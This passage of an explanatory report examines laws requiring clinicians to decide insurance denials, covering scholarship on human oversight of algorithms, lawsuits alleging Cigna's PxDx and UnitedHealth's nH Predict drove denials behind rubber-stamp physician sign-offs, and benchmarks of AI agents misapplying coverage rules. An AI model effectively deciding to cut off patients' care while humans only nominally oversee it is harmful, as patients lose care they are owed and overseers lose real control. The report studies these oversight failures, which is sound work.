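Elish's article concerns public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and she doesn't think every automated system creates a crumple zone. When the Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses, the blame fell on the manufacturer. The operators had no way to see the malfunction, and the publicity came after months of investigation. A clinician who had the patient's notes on the screen would find it harder to escape blame, because they could have read the evidence. Crootof and colleagues say that American judges regularly assign liability for accidents involving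 robots to a human in the loop. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that these failures are often outside the person's control and that the law should avoid "scapegoating".

Crootof and colleagues accept that a person may legitimately bear responsibility if they have "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. This answers Elish's objection, but only when an insurer gives its clinicians all four. Otherwise, the clinician's signature can make accountability worse by drawing attention away from whoever designed the process.

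### Fair treatment

1. A refusal of care is serious enough that the insurer owes the patient individual consideration and reasons they can contest.
2. A model judges the patient by patterns in other people's records and may be unable to explain the result.
3. Therefore a person should consider and explain each refusal.

Members of Congress made the second point in a June 2024 letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. They complained that AI tools in Medicare Advantage produce "generalizations instead of person-centered approaches to care".

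Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the argument from dignity. In the strong version, letting a machine make an important decision about someone is disrespectful in itself, however good the decision is. In the weaker version, human reviewers matter because of what they do, such as considering unusual circumstances, giving reasons and hearing a challenge. The strong version is hard to reconcile with a mandate that requires a person only for refusals, because software that approves a request also treats the patient as data. Legislatures that allow automated approvals seem to rely on the weaker version, unless they think that only a refusal needs a human decision.

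But software might be able to do some of these things well. Suppose that a minute after submitting the request, the doctor receives an automated refusal with an explanation that the file shows two weeks of physical therapy, the policy requires four, and a documented reason for stopping would satisfy the exception. The doctor adds the missing note, and a clinician decides the appeal that afternoon. Many patients would prefer this to waiting a week for a physician's form letter. Crootof and colleagues warn that a human explanation of a model's output can be a rationalisation after the fact, so the physician's reasons may not be the real ones either.

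This objection's weak point is its reliance on appeals. According to Stanford Medicine's summary of an interview with Mello, a large share of denials can be reversed, but many health systems don't have the staff to appeal every case. A patient's chance of having a person consider their case would then depend on how many people their hospital employs to write appeals. An insurer would have a decent case for automating the first refusal if it made appeals easy and decided them within hours, but not if it took the full 30 days.

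### Restraint

1. Refusing care can save an insurer money, so if denials cost almost nothing to issue, it will be tempted to issue too many.
2. A clinician can decide only a limited number of cases in a day.
3. Therefore requiring a clinician for each denial restrains the number of unjustified denials.

Requiring a person can slow a process down, which Crootof and colleagues call a "friction" role. They compare it to requiring human approval of individual trades to slow high-frequency trading. Mello and colleagues describe the corresponding fear in prior authorisation, that cheaper reviews could "supercharge a flawed process".

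The less time a clinician spends on each file, the less a mandate restrains denials. In an eight-hour day, one reviewer can decide 48 denials at ten minutes each, or 960 at thirty seconds each. If the rule sets no minimum time, an insurer can remove most of the restraint by hurrying its staff.

The same limit delays care. Clear approvals go straight through, but files that the model proposes to deny must wait for a clinician, so a patient wrongly marked for denial has to wait for the mistake to be corrected. Deadlines such as the seven-day limit in Medicare Advantage help. An insurer with a deadline and too few clinicians has to hire more, approve more requests or send files back for more documents. Only the first two are good for patients, so it matters whether a mandate covers delays as well as denials.

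Even with a strict deadline, friction is a crude safeguard. It adds as much work to justified denials as to unjustified ones, and an insurer short of reviewers won't necessarily drop the unjustified ones first.

### Green's objection to human oversight

All four arguments depend on the person doing something useful. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that the person usually does not. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input.

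Green argues that most of the evidence suggests people can't do the oversight these policies require. They follow bad recommendations and reject good ones, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green then argues that the policies legitimise flawed tools, because officials and the public accept software they might otherwise reject, believing that a person will catch its mistakes.

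Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is only useful if it can change a sentence, in which case it has to be good enough to do so.

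An insurer faces the same dilemma. If its model isn't good enough to deny a request on its own, the insurer needs to explain why a clinician should see the model's recommendation at all. The software could instead find the relevant notes without recommending a decision, an approach Green considers promising.

Green would shift the burden of proof. Policymakers should assume that "human oversight is likely to be ineffective, unless proven otherwise", and an agency that wants to use an algorithm would have to pass two stages:

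- The agency justifies the algorithm in writing. It shows that the use is acceptable in principle, that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes, and that the decision doesn't need more individual discretion than an algorithm allows. If people will oversee the algorithm, the agency tests whether they can, first in experiments with laypeople and then with practitioners, and plans how to monitor them afterwards.
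- The public or a democratically accountable body, such as a city council, reviews the justification and decides whether to approve it.

Green explicitly rejects simply removing the person. He would let an algorithm decide mostly alone only where it has proved trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. That might cover counting weeks of therapy, but not judging whether pain was a good reason to stop. Under his approach, clinicians would decide denials without the model if the insurer couldn't show that its reviewers catch the model's errors.

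Green's first step may be too pessimistic for prior authorisation. He wrote mainly about government, although he says much of the analysis applies elsewhere. He also cites one evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He says it is "an open empirical question" how far better design could improve oversight, and experiments on reviewers provide direct evidence on this.

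Green's second step fits the newer insurance laws better than the older ones. The rule that a clinician must decide denials predates AI, so legislators can't have adopted it to make AI acceptable. But Becker said SB 1120 would add safeguards "without discouraging companies from using this new technology", which is close to the kind of reassurance that worries Green.

### What is the person for?

Crootof and colleagues cite Green's evidence and agree that people in the loop are often ineffective. They argue that lawmakers should specify what the person is there to do, then regulate the whole system so that the person can do it. They call the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker notices that software is inflexible, adds a flexible human and expects the best of both. But the person can end up trusting the software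 too much to think about its decisions, which also come too fast for careful review.

The article lists nine roles for the person: correcting errors, providing a backup when the system fails, justifying decisions, protecting dignity, taking responsibility, serving as proof that somebody has done something, slowing the process, preserving a job, and helping users deal with the system. These roles need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who only explains it needs to understand the model's reasons but doesn't need the power to overrule it. The table shows how five of the roles apply to the denied injection.

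| Role | What the clinician would need |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors | The full notes and the power to approve the injection |
| Justifying the decision | The criterion the request failed and the evidence for that finding |
| Taking responsibility | Enough time and information, and freedom to disagree with the insurer |
| Slowing the process | A minimum review time or a limit on daily cases |
| Standing in as proof of action | Only a signature |

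A law that says "a clinician must decide" doesn't specify which of these roles the clinician must fill, so an insurer could satisfy its wording with the last one. The law's stated purpose may also be incomplete. Crootof and colleagues warn that professionals can present a wish to protect their jobs as a concern about accuracy. The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 physicians, sponsored SB 1120. Its members may have wanted to preserve work for physician reviewers, but treating doctors also benefit when insurers deny fewer of their requests.

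American railway regulation shows what designing for a role can involve. Designers of certain automatic train-control systems must limit how much information the operator has to process, give adequate warning before the operator must act, and guard against over-reliance on the machine. Companies must also document their assumptions about human performance so that they can check them later. An insurer could likewise record how many wrong recommendations it expects its clinicians to catch, then test the clinicians with files whose correct outcome it knows. Crootof and colleagues concede that such heavy regulation may be harder to justify where failures don't threaten life, but some denials of care do threaten patients' lives.

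The two proposals are partly compatible. Green wants proof that oversight works, and nobody can supply it without first saying what the oversight is supposed to achieve. But Green would keep the algorithm out of the decision until that proof exists, whereas Crootof and colleagues take no general position on whether to delegate decisions to algorithms.

### Why denials and not approvals?

A model can also be confidently wrong when it approves a request. A mandate that covers only denials therefore also assumes that a wrongful denial is worse than a wrongful approval, and there are several reasons to think so. A wrongful denial can cause serious illness or death, and the harm falls on one patient, while the cost of an unnecessary treatment is usually spread across everyone who pays premiums or taxes. A denial also overrules a doctor who has examined the patient. The insurer already has a financial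 reason to look for wrongful approvals, but much less reason to look for wrongful denials.

This premise explains why denials need more scrutiny than approvals, but it doesn't by itself justify reviewing all of them. In the earlier routing example, the confidence threshold for skipping review was 0.995 for a denial that would do $10,000 of harm if wrong. It would be 0.95 for an approval that would do $1,000 of harm if wrong. Even under the higher threshold, a denial could skip review if the model were confident enough. To require review at every level of confidence, a legislature must also believe that the confidence score is unreliable near the top of its range, or that the patient is entitled to something besides accuracy, such as individual consideration or a person who answers for the decision.

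The drawback of the one-sided mandate is more unnecessary care. Crootof and colleagues note that reducing one kind of error typically increases the other. A mandate that makes denials slower and more expensive than approvals encourages insurers to approve doubtful requests. Lenert and colleagues call prior authorisation a possible "necessary evil" because, despite its delays, it lets insurers avoid paying for redundant, expensive or ineffective care.

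Some of that care is also harmful. A patient who receives an unnecessary spinal injection takes on the risks of the procedure and may put off a treatment that would have worked. An approved patient has nothing to appeal, so an insurer would have to audit a sample of automated approvals to find the error. The case for reviewing only denials is weakest for treatments that are both risky and often unnecessary, since wrongly approving one could hurt the patient more than wrongly denying it.

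## What makes a human review count as a review?

Laws that reserve denials for clinicians rarely specify how much a clinician must read or think before signing one. Lawsuits against several large insurers have raised this question in court. The cases against Cigna and UnitedHealth have not gone to trial, so the plaintiffs' allegations remain unproven, although judges have ruled on some points of law.

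### Cigna's PxDx system

Cigna developed PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", more than a decade ago to process bills for common and fairly cheap tests and treatments. This is claims review, not prior authorisation, because the patient has already had the test or treatment and only the payment is in question. Software compares the procedure code on the bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers that procedure medically necessary. When the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. When they don't, Cigna sends the claim to one of its medical directors, a physician, to sign the denial.

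In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records and interviews with former staff, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials take a doctor 100 hours. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing any patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Maryland's insurance regulator told the reporters that directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law.

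Cigna rejects this account, saying in its fact sheet that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, that 94% of the claims checked are paid automatically, and that PxDx is "simple sorting technology" with no algorithms or AI. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* (Becker's) reports that the company also told reporters that mismatched claims go to a physician for individual review, at most 50 at a time. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (Danas and Tishyevich, 2025), a court filing in which each side summarises its case, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim".

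The two sides disagree more about how long the doctors took than about what they read. Cigna's list of what its doctors reviewed doesn't mention the patient's medical notes. Whether PxDx is AI matters much less. Cigna (2025) denies in its formal answer to the lawsuit that PxDx is even an "algorithm", but under California's rule only a licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, whatever the software is called.

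A better defence of PxDx is that these claims needed no clinical judgement. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created the system, told ProPublica that manual review of every rejection would be an "administrative hassle" and mean hiring many more doctors. If a policy covers vitamin D tests only for certain diagnoses and the bill lists none of them, a doctor who reads the whole file may reach the same answer more slowly. Cigna adds that the treating doctor can resubmit the claim with a corrected code.

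Cigna's denial letters could cite lack of medical necessity, and many states require a physician to review denials made on that ground. Cigna says its process resembles Medicare's, but ProPublica reports that the automatic system in Medicare and Medicaid blocks wrongly coded claims and doesn't reject payment on medical grounds. An insurer can treat a mismatch between diagnosis and test as a coding error and ask for a corrected code, but it makes a clinical claim when it tells a patient that the test was medically unnecessary.

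Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received such a letter about a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his records and found that the test had been medically necessary. A single case chosen by reporters can't show how often PxDx was wrong, but this one shows that a doctor can refer to a patient's records and still give a poor reason for a denial.

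PxDx also made small claims worth denying. Former executives told ProPublica that a conventional denial, with a nurse and then a doctor reviewing the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, and a company presentation estimated that this would add more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. The estimated saving was roughly $135 per denial, less than a conventional review would have cost. This supports the argument that requiring a real review restrains denials, although it doesn't show how many of those nerve tests patients needed.

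### The ruling in Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. Under their health plans, a medical director was to determine medical necessity, and Cigna argued that it had met this requirement because doctors operated PxDx. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss. On such a motion, a judge mainly decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law if it occurred, so for most of the ruling Drozd assumed that PxDx worked as the plaintiffs described.

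In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Judge Drozd rejected Cigna's argument, ruling that the company could not reasonably interpret the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". For the same reasons, he allowed a claim under California's rule on licensed professionals to proceed. He also noted that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

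Cigna also argued that ERISA, the federal law on employers' benefit plans, displaced the California claim. Drozd disagreed because the California rule regulates insurance, which ERISA leaves to the states. He reasoned that the rule changes what insurers may sell, because Californians can no longer accept a lower premium in return for letting someone or something other than a licensed professional decide medical necessity.

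In the order, the court interprets a contract and a statute but doesn't find that Cigna's doctors behaved as the plaintiffs allege. On one disputed fact, the court accepted Cigna's evidence that PxDx had not processed the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, so those three could not sue over the system. The court also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because none had identified the plan terms that entitled them to coverage. A patient can therefore have a good argument that the review was defective without showing that the insurer owes them money.

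Both sides were still gathering evidence on the remaining claims in August 2026, when their lawyers filed a *Joint Stipulation* (Morbey and Nicholson, 2026) to extend the deadlines. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The lawyers proposed an October 29, 2026 deadline for the plaintiffs to seek class certification, which would let the case cover other patients in the same position. An earlier order had set the trial for November 2027. Cigna faces similar allegations in *Snyder v. Cigna*, a class action in Connecticut.

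### nH Predict and the difference between signing and deciding

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that reviews such care for Medicare Advantage plans and that UnitedHealth bought in 2020. Its work includes prior authorisation of nursing-facility stays and concurrent review once the patient is there, so a denial can end care that the patient is still receiving.

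In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict model in place of doctors to deny coverage. According to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, the complaint relies on reporting by the news outlet Stat to say the company disciplined and dismissed employees who didn't follow the model's projections. The plaintiffs say they had to pay up to $70,000 out of pocket to continue their care. In *Barrows v. Humana*, patients make a similar allegation about nH Predict.

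UnitedHealth says physicians made the decisions. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its lawyers write that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage but cannot deny it. When coordinators can't determine that care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians, who individually review the clinical information. The lawyers call nH Predict a "care support tool" for planning. Becker's reports in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that a spokesperson for Optum, another UnitedHealth business, likewise said nobody uses it to make coverage determinations.

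If this description is accurate, UnitedHealth's process has the form that a one-sided mandate requires, but the model could still determine the result. Suppose nH Predict projects a 14-day stay, like the model in CMS's example. The coordinator refers the case on day 14 and notes that the patient has reached the projected date, and a busy medical director agrees. A physician has signed the denial, but the projection largely determined when coverage ended. Another director with the same title and formal authority might read the therapy notes, see that the patient still can't get out of bed safely, and extend the stay.

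A useful test is whether different evidence in the patient's record could have changed the decision. According to the plaintiffs' account of PxDx, no doctor opened the medical notes, so nothing in them could have changed the decision. The public evidence on nH Predict doesn't show whether reviews involving it pass this test.

The judge in *Lokken* ruled in February 2025 that federal Medicare law displaced several of the plaintiffs' claims, but not those for breach of contract and breach of good faith. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), the remaining question was whether UnitedHealth had followed its written statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The plaintiffs in *Kisting-Leung* also rely partly on a promise in their plans. Such promises are a weak basis for a general standard, since an insurer could remove them from next year's documents.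 Patients would then have to rely on statutes and regulations.

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to "supplant physician decision-making" and on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. The order also covers the performance evaluations, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on care. UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose the source code or the underlying data. This is probably a sensible division, because code can show how the model arrived at 14 days but not how the company treated a coordinator who recommended 20.

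The order expressly defers the question of whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage determinations. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to seek class certification and set a December 2027 deadline for the case to be ready for trial. KFF reported in May 2026 that patients' class actions over algorithmic denials were still moving through the courts.

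### The UMR settlement

In a case against UMR, a company that administers employers' health plans, the US Labor Department alleged that UMR automatically denied claims in bulk, with no human reviewer and without the individual evaluation of medical necessity that the plans required. KFF notes that the automation didn't necessarily involve AI. The case ended in a settlement that created a fund to compensate members for improperly denied claims.

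The settlement did not establish that the allegations were true, and it produced no judicial definition of an adequate review. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but KFF says no guidance or updated regulation has yet interpreted that phrase for AI tools. The case does show that regulators can pursue bulk denials under rules that don't mention AI, and the penalty can include compensation for patients.

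### A checklist for a valid review

These disputes and the rules on denials suggest seven conditions for a valid review. No statute or ruling described here requires all seven, and their legal status varies. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), a law firm's client alert, says recent class actions raise the question of how much human involvement is "sufficient".

| Condition | Status | Basis |
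|---|---|---|
| A qualified reviewer | Widely required | Medicare Advantage and Medicaid managed care rules; many state laws |
| Access to the full record | Partly required | Medicare Advantage, California and Washington require attention to the patient's history and the doctor's recommendation; Indiana requires review of the record before downcoding |
| Enough time | Mostly proposed | Crootof and colleagues; the *Kisting-Leung* ruling treats 1.2 seconds as too short, assuming the allegation is true |
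| Authority to disagree | Implied, but rarely spelled out | Laws that reserve the decision for a clinician; Crootof and colleagues propose it explicitly |
| Independent reasoning | Required in some states | Arizona and Utah; Maryland and Nebraska have the weaker rule that AI alone may not deny care |
| A named signatory | Required in some states | California requires the plan to give the treating doctor a name and telephone number; Washington requires the reviewer's qualifications |
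| Reasons specific to the patient | Partly required | CMS requires a specific reason for many denials; MACPAC recommends guidance that each denial rest on the patient's needs |

The law is clearest about the reviewer's qualifications, which an insurer can prove with a copy of a licence. It is much less clear about how much time and authority the reviewer must have, although both affect whether the reviewer can use those qualifications.

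A legislature could set a minimum number of minutes per file, but this would waste time on simple cases, and a reviewer could comply by leaving a file open while doing something else. A daily limit on cases is harder to evade, though it would also have to allow for some files being much longer than others. The *Kisting-Leung* ruling indicates that 1.2 seconds is not enough, but not how much time would be.

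Reviewers with the authority to disagree are unlikely to use it if doing so damages their careers. That is why the allegation about discipline in *Lokken* matters, and why the court allowed the plaintiffs to see the relevant records. ProPublica reported that Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. Cigna says its directors have no incentive to deny claims. Both statements could be true, because rewarding doctors for speed discourages them from opening the file even if they gain nothing by denying claims.

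A clinician can reason independently and still agree with the software, but it is hard to prove that they checked the notes first, because their signature would look the same if they had agreed automatically. The insurer's written reasons can help, but only if they are specific to the patient. If the insurer writes "The notes show two weeks of therapy and give no reason for stopping", the treating doctor can point to the part of the record that shows otherwise. They can't do this with "Does not meet our criteria", which could apply to thousands of files.

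A signature and a good explanation mainly help the patient challenge the decision afterwards. They can't replace a reviewer's time, authority, independent thought and access to the record, which determine whether the evidence could have changed the decision.

### A file that passes on paper

Suppose an auditor examines the denial of the spinal injection for the patient with sciatica. The insurer's log shows that Dr Lee, a licensed specialist in pain medicine, reviewed the request with the full clinical record available. The denial letter gives her name and telephone number and explains that the file shows too little physical therapy and no documented reason for stopping it. The insurer seems to have met every condition that an auditor can easily check.

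Software wrote the explanation before Dr Lee saw the file. Her screen showed a summary and a recommendation to deny. She didn't open the tab containing the clinical notes, where the physical therapist had recorded on page 11 that the exercises were too painful to continue. She had 600 files to finish in an eight-hour day, or 48 seconds for each, and her manager received a monthly list of reviewers who often rejected the software's recommendations.

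The denial is wrong under the insurer's own policy, but whether the review was unlawful depends on the rule. If the law requires only that a licensed physician issue the denial, the insurer has probably complied. In California or Washington, the patient could argue that Dr Lee failed to consider the clinical history, and in Arizona, that she relied solely on the software's recommendation. The *Kisting-Leung* ruling would support these arguments, but Dr Lee spent 40 times as long as the doctors in that case allegedly did, and a court might treat her review differently for that reason. The patient would also have to find out that Dr Lee did not open the tab, which neither the letter nor the log shows.

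A proper review might have taken only a few minutes. If the screen had shown the therapist's notes beside the recommendation, Dr Lee could have found the explanation and approved the injection. If she had instead read that the patient stopped therapy to go on holiday, she could have denied the request for a good reason. Either decision would have come from a real review because it would have depended on what she found in the notes.

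## How does the mandate change an automated decision pipeline?

Before Dr Lee saw the file, software had read the records, compared them with the policy and sent the request to a clinician. A human-approval mandate changes one branch of this process by barring the software from issuing a denial itself. That affects how many files clinicians must read, how long they can spend on each, and which requests the insurer finds worth refusing.

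### From the doctor's request to the insurer's log

Public descriptions of these pipelines are mostly outlines from vendors, but researchers have built a detailed imitation of one. Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026), in *χ-Bench*, tested AI agents in simulated healthcare offices, with a handbook they developed with clinicians and operations leaders at Johns Hopkins Medicine. Together these accounts suggest nine steps, shown here for the spinal injection:

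1. At intake, software records the procedure and diagnosis codes and turns scanned pages into text.
2. A completeness check confirms that the file includes the examination notes, the imaging and the pain score.
3. An extraction step finds the relevant evidence, such as the physical therapist's notes.
4. A comparison step checks that evidence against each coverage criterion. In the simulator, the record for each criterion contains the policy's wording, the section it comes from and the facts in the chart that bear on it.
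5. The model produces a score, the probability that the request meets the criteria.
6. A routing rule uses the score to choose between an automatic decision and a human one.
7. A person decides the remaining requests. In the simulator, a nurse can approve, ask for more information or pass the case to a physician, and only the physician can deny it.
8. The insurer sends a notice of the decision, with reasons if it is a denial.
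9. A log records what happened at each step.

An insurer can use different software for different steps. Genzeon, one of the vendors in Medicare's pilot, uses fixed-rule programs for intake and AI to summarise records, compare them with guidelines and sort cases by complexity, according to TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model*.

A mistake at an early step can make the final score misleading. Suppose the therapist's note is smudged, and the extraction step finds a 60% chance that the patient stopped therapy for personal reasons and a 40% chance that the cause was pain. If it passes on only the more likely reading, the comparison step will treat that reading as fact and report that the request almost certainly fails. The score will no longer reflect the 40% chance that the policy's exception applies.

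Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, call this "hardening" a prediction. In their hypothetical example, a model examines a patient with chest discomfort and gives acid reflux a probability of 52%, muscle pain 18% and three dangerous conditions 30% between them. Among patients who really have reflux, 0.1% die or have a cardiac arrest within 30 days. Weighting the risk of each condition by its probability gives a very different figure for this patient:

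4% × 50% + 18% × 15% + 8% × 10% + 70% × 0.1% ≈ 5.6%

The 70% combines reflux and muscle pain, which carry the same low risk. The total is more than 50 times the risk for the most likely diagnosis alone. An insurer whose rule for heart imaging uses only the most likely diagnosis could refuse a scan that this patient needs. The weighted sum assumes that the probabilities are right and that the risk within each condition doesn't depend on anything else about the patient. Humpherys and Jones show that when the second assumption fails, the sum can be less accurate than the risk for the most likely diagnosis, even if the model is well calibrated.

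### How well language models do this work

The agents in the simulated offices failed most of their tasks. Chen and colleagues tested 30 combinations of a model and the software that runs it on 75 tasks, split equally among the doctor's office, the insurer's review team and a care management service. The best agent completed 41.3% of the insurer's tasks and 28.0% of all tasks. When one agent had to do all 25 insurer tasks in a single session, its success rate fell from 32.0% to 2.7%.

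An attempt succeeded only if it passed every check on the case's final status and on the written reasons, so an agent could make the right coverage decision and still fail. These figures therefore don't mean that the agents made the wrong decision in most cases. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, and the researchers had no strong human baseline.

Across all three kinds of work, 35.4% of the agent's failures came from poor clinical or procedural judgement and 13.2% from breaches of policy, mostly because the agent misread a criterion. Invented information accounted for only 0.8%. A clinician who checks only that the quoted evidence appears in the notes would therefore miss most of these errors, because the agent had usually found real evidence but misapplied the rule.

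*Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement*, the South Korean study described earlier, tested six models on the simpler task of applying coverage rules to a list of patient characteristics. Overall accuracy ranged from 77.9% to 88.7%. When a file lacked necessary information, the models wrongly classified the patient as eligible in 28.4% to 50% of cases and as ineligible in at most 5.4%. Asking the models to check each condition step by step made no significant difference.

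When information was missing, the models mostly erred in the patient's favour. A similar model might assume that the sciatica patient had completed four weeks of therapy and approve the injection. A one-sided mandate wouldn't catch this mistake, because it doesn't require anyone to review approvals.

Another approach is to have the model do less of the reasoning. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) describes a system that finds the relevant passages of a coverage policy, turns them into explicit facts and rules, and produces a rationale that a human reviewer can check. One of the three researchers works at Optum AI, part of the company that owns UnitedHealthcare. The system cut the cost of running the model by 44% and raised the F1 score by 4.5%. F1 combines the share of relevant items a system finds with the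 share of its findings that are correct. The accuracy gain is modest, but explicit rules would help a clinician see which criterion the request failed, according to the software.

Software that writes doctors' prior authorisation letters may also change the scores. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, the best model did well mainly because its letters addressed insurers' likely reasons for denial, such as a requirement to try a cheaper drug first. If doctors adopt such tools, an insurer's model could score requests higher because the letters are better, even though the patients are no different. The insurer would then need to recalibrate its model.

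### Removing the deny branch

Let *p* be the probability that a request meets the criteria. If the model is 99% confident that a request fails, then *p* is 0.01. Without a mandate, an insurer can route requests with two thresholds, for example 0.98 and 0.02:

```
if p >= 0.98:
    approve
else if p <= 0.02:
    deny
else:
    send to a clinician
```

A one-sided mandate removes the middle branch:

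```
if p >= 0.98:
    approve
else:
    send to a clinician
```

Requests that the model would have denied now join the same queue as the ones it was unsure about.

The insurer must then decide whether clinicians see the score. Showing it could help them find the difficult cases, but it also encourages automation bias. Hiding it removes only part of the problem, because clinicians who know how the pipeline works know that every request in the queue is one the software did not approve.

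### What happens to 10,000 requests

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests. The model predicts with high confidence that 7,500 meet the criteria and 1,000 fail them. Its predictions for the other 1,500 are uncertain. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | No mandate | Mandate, same time per case | Mandate, same total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that clinicians read | 1,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
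| Minutes per case | 12 | 12 | 7.2 |
| Total hours | 300 | 500 | 300 |

Suppose also that 5% of the model's 1,000 confident denials are wrong, which is 50 patients. This model is overconfident, since a calibrated model with a 98% threshold would make at most about 20 such errors. Without the mandate, all 50 wrong denials go out, and only an appeal can reverse them. With the mandate, 40 wrong denials remain if reviewers catch 20% of the errors, and 10 remain if they catch 80%.

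At $50 per review, the extra 1,000 reviews cost $50,000. Preventing one wrong denial therefore costs $5,000 if reviewers catch 20% of the errors and $1,250 if they catch 80%. If a wrong denial does $2,500 of harm, the reviews are worth their cost only when the catch rate exceeds 40%. If it does $10,000 of harm, a catch rate above 10% is enough. This assumes that reviewers don't approve requests the model was right to refuse.

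If the insurer does not pay for the extra 200 hours, each review gets only 7.2 minutes, and the 1,500 uncertain cases lose time because they used to get 12. A clinician's judgement is probably most useful in these cases, so a mandate without extra staff could prevent some errors among the confident denials but cause new ones among the uncertain cases.

Some reviewers have worked much faster than this. Gail Miller, a physician, told ProPublica that her supervisor at EviCore, a company that reviews requests for insurers, set a minimum of 15 decisions an hour, or one every four minutes. At that rate, clinicians could read all 2,500 files in 167 hours, so an insurer could comply with the mandate in little more than half of the original 300 hours.

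### When paying is cheaper than reviewing

A mandate also changes which requests an insurer wants to refuse. Let *s* be the price of the service and *r* the cost of a review. Approving a request without review costs the plan *s*. Sending it to an accurate reviewer costs *r*, plus *s* if the request turns out to meet the criteria, which happens with probability *p*. A plan that only wants to minimise its costs will approve without review when

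*s* < *r* + *ps*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *r*/*s*.

If a review costs $50, the plan approves a $1,000 service without review when *p* is above 0.95. For a $100 service, the threshold is 0.5. If the service costs $50 or less, a review can't save more than it costs, so the plan approves every request.

Without the mandate, the plan has a third option, letting software deny the request at almost no immediate cost. Appeals, penalties and unhappy customers may discourage this, but their costs come later and only for some denials. Under the mandate, every denial costs at least *r*, so the plan will deny a request only if it expects to save more than that. Cigna's PxDx system, which made small claims worth denying, shows what can happen when review costs almost nothing.

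The charge does much less to deter denials of expensive care. A $50 review costs half as much as a $100 blood test but only 0.5% as much as a $10,000 operation, although being denied the operation may harm the patient far more.

This rule assumes that the model is calibrated, that reviewers are always right, that a refusal saves the whole price of the service, that the plan considers only its own spending, and that a review affects only the request in question. Most of these assumptions don't hold for real insurers, and two of the differences make reviews more profitable than the formula implies.

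Reviews discourage future requests. EviCore told Vermont's Medicaid programme in 2019 that requests had fallen by 16% for radiology scans and 38% for cardiology scans in a little over a year. An EviCore executive called this the "sentinel effect" and compared it to a sheriff arriving in town. The company attributes the decline to better medical practice, while doctors told ProPublica that fighting EviCore was so difficult that they gave up on legitimate requests. Under either explanation, the plan saves money because doctors submit fewer requests.

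Reviewers also sometimes refuse valid requests. If they refuse a fraction *e* of them and those patients don't appeal, the expected cost of a review falls to *r* + *p*(1 − *e*)*s*. If *e* is greater than *r*/*s*, the plan then saves money by sending even requests it is certain are valid to review. For a $1,000 service, this happens when reviewers refuse more than 5% of valid requests. The mandate therefore restrains a cost-minimising insurer only if its reviewers are accurate or its patients appeal.

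### Approve-only software and "the dial"

Some vendors have removed automatic denials from their products. Humata Health, which reviews Medicare requests in Oklahoma, uses a system that can only approve requests, according to *AI Prior Authorization* (Pennic, 2025). Anything the system doesn't immediately approve goes to a clinician. Humata aims to handle 90% of requests without human involvement, and another vendor, Cohere Health, claims to automate up to 90%, according to TechTarget. These are the companies' own figures, and they don't show how many of the automatic approvals were correct.

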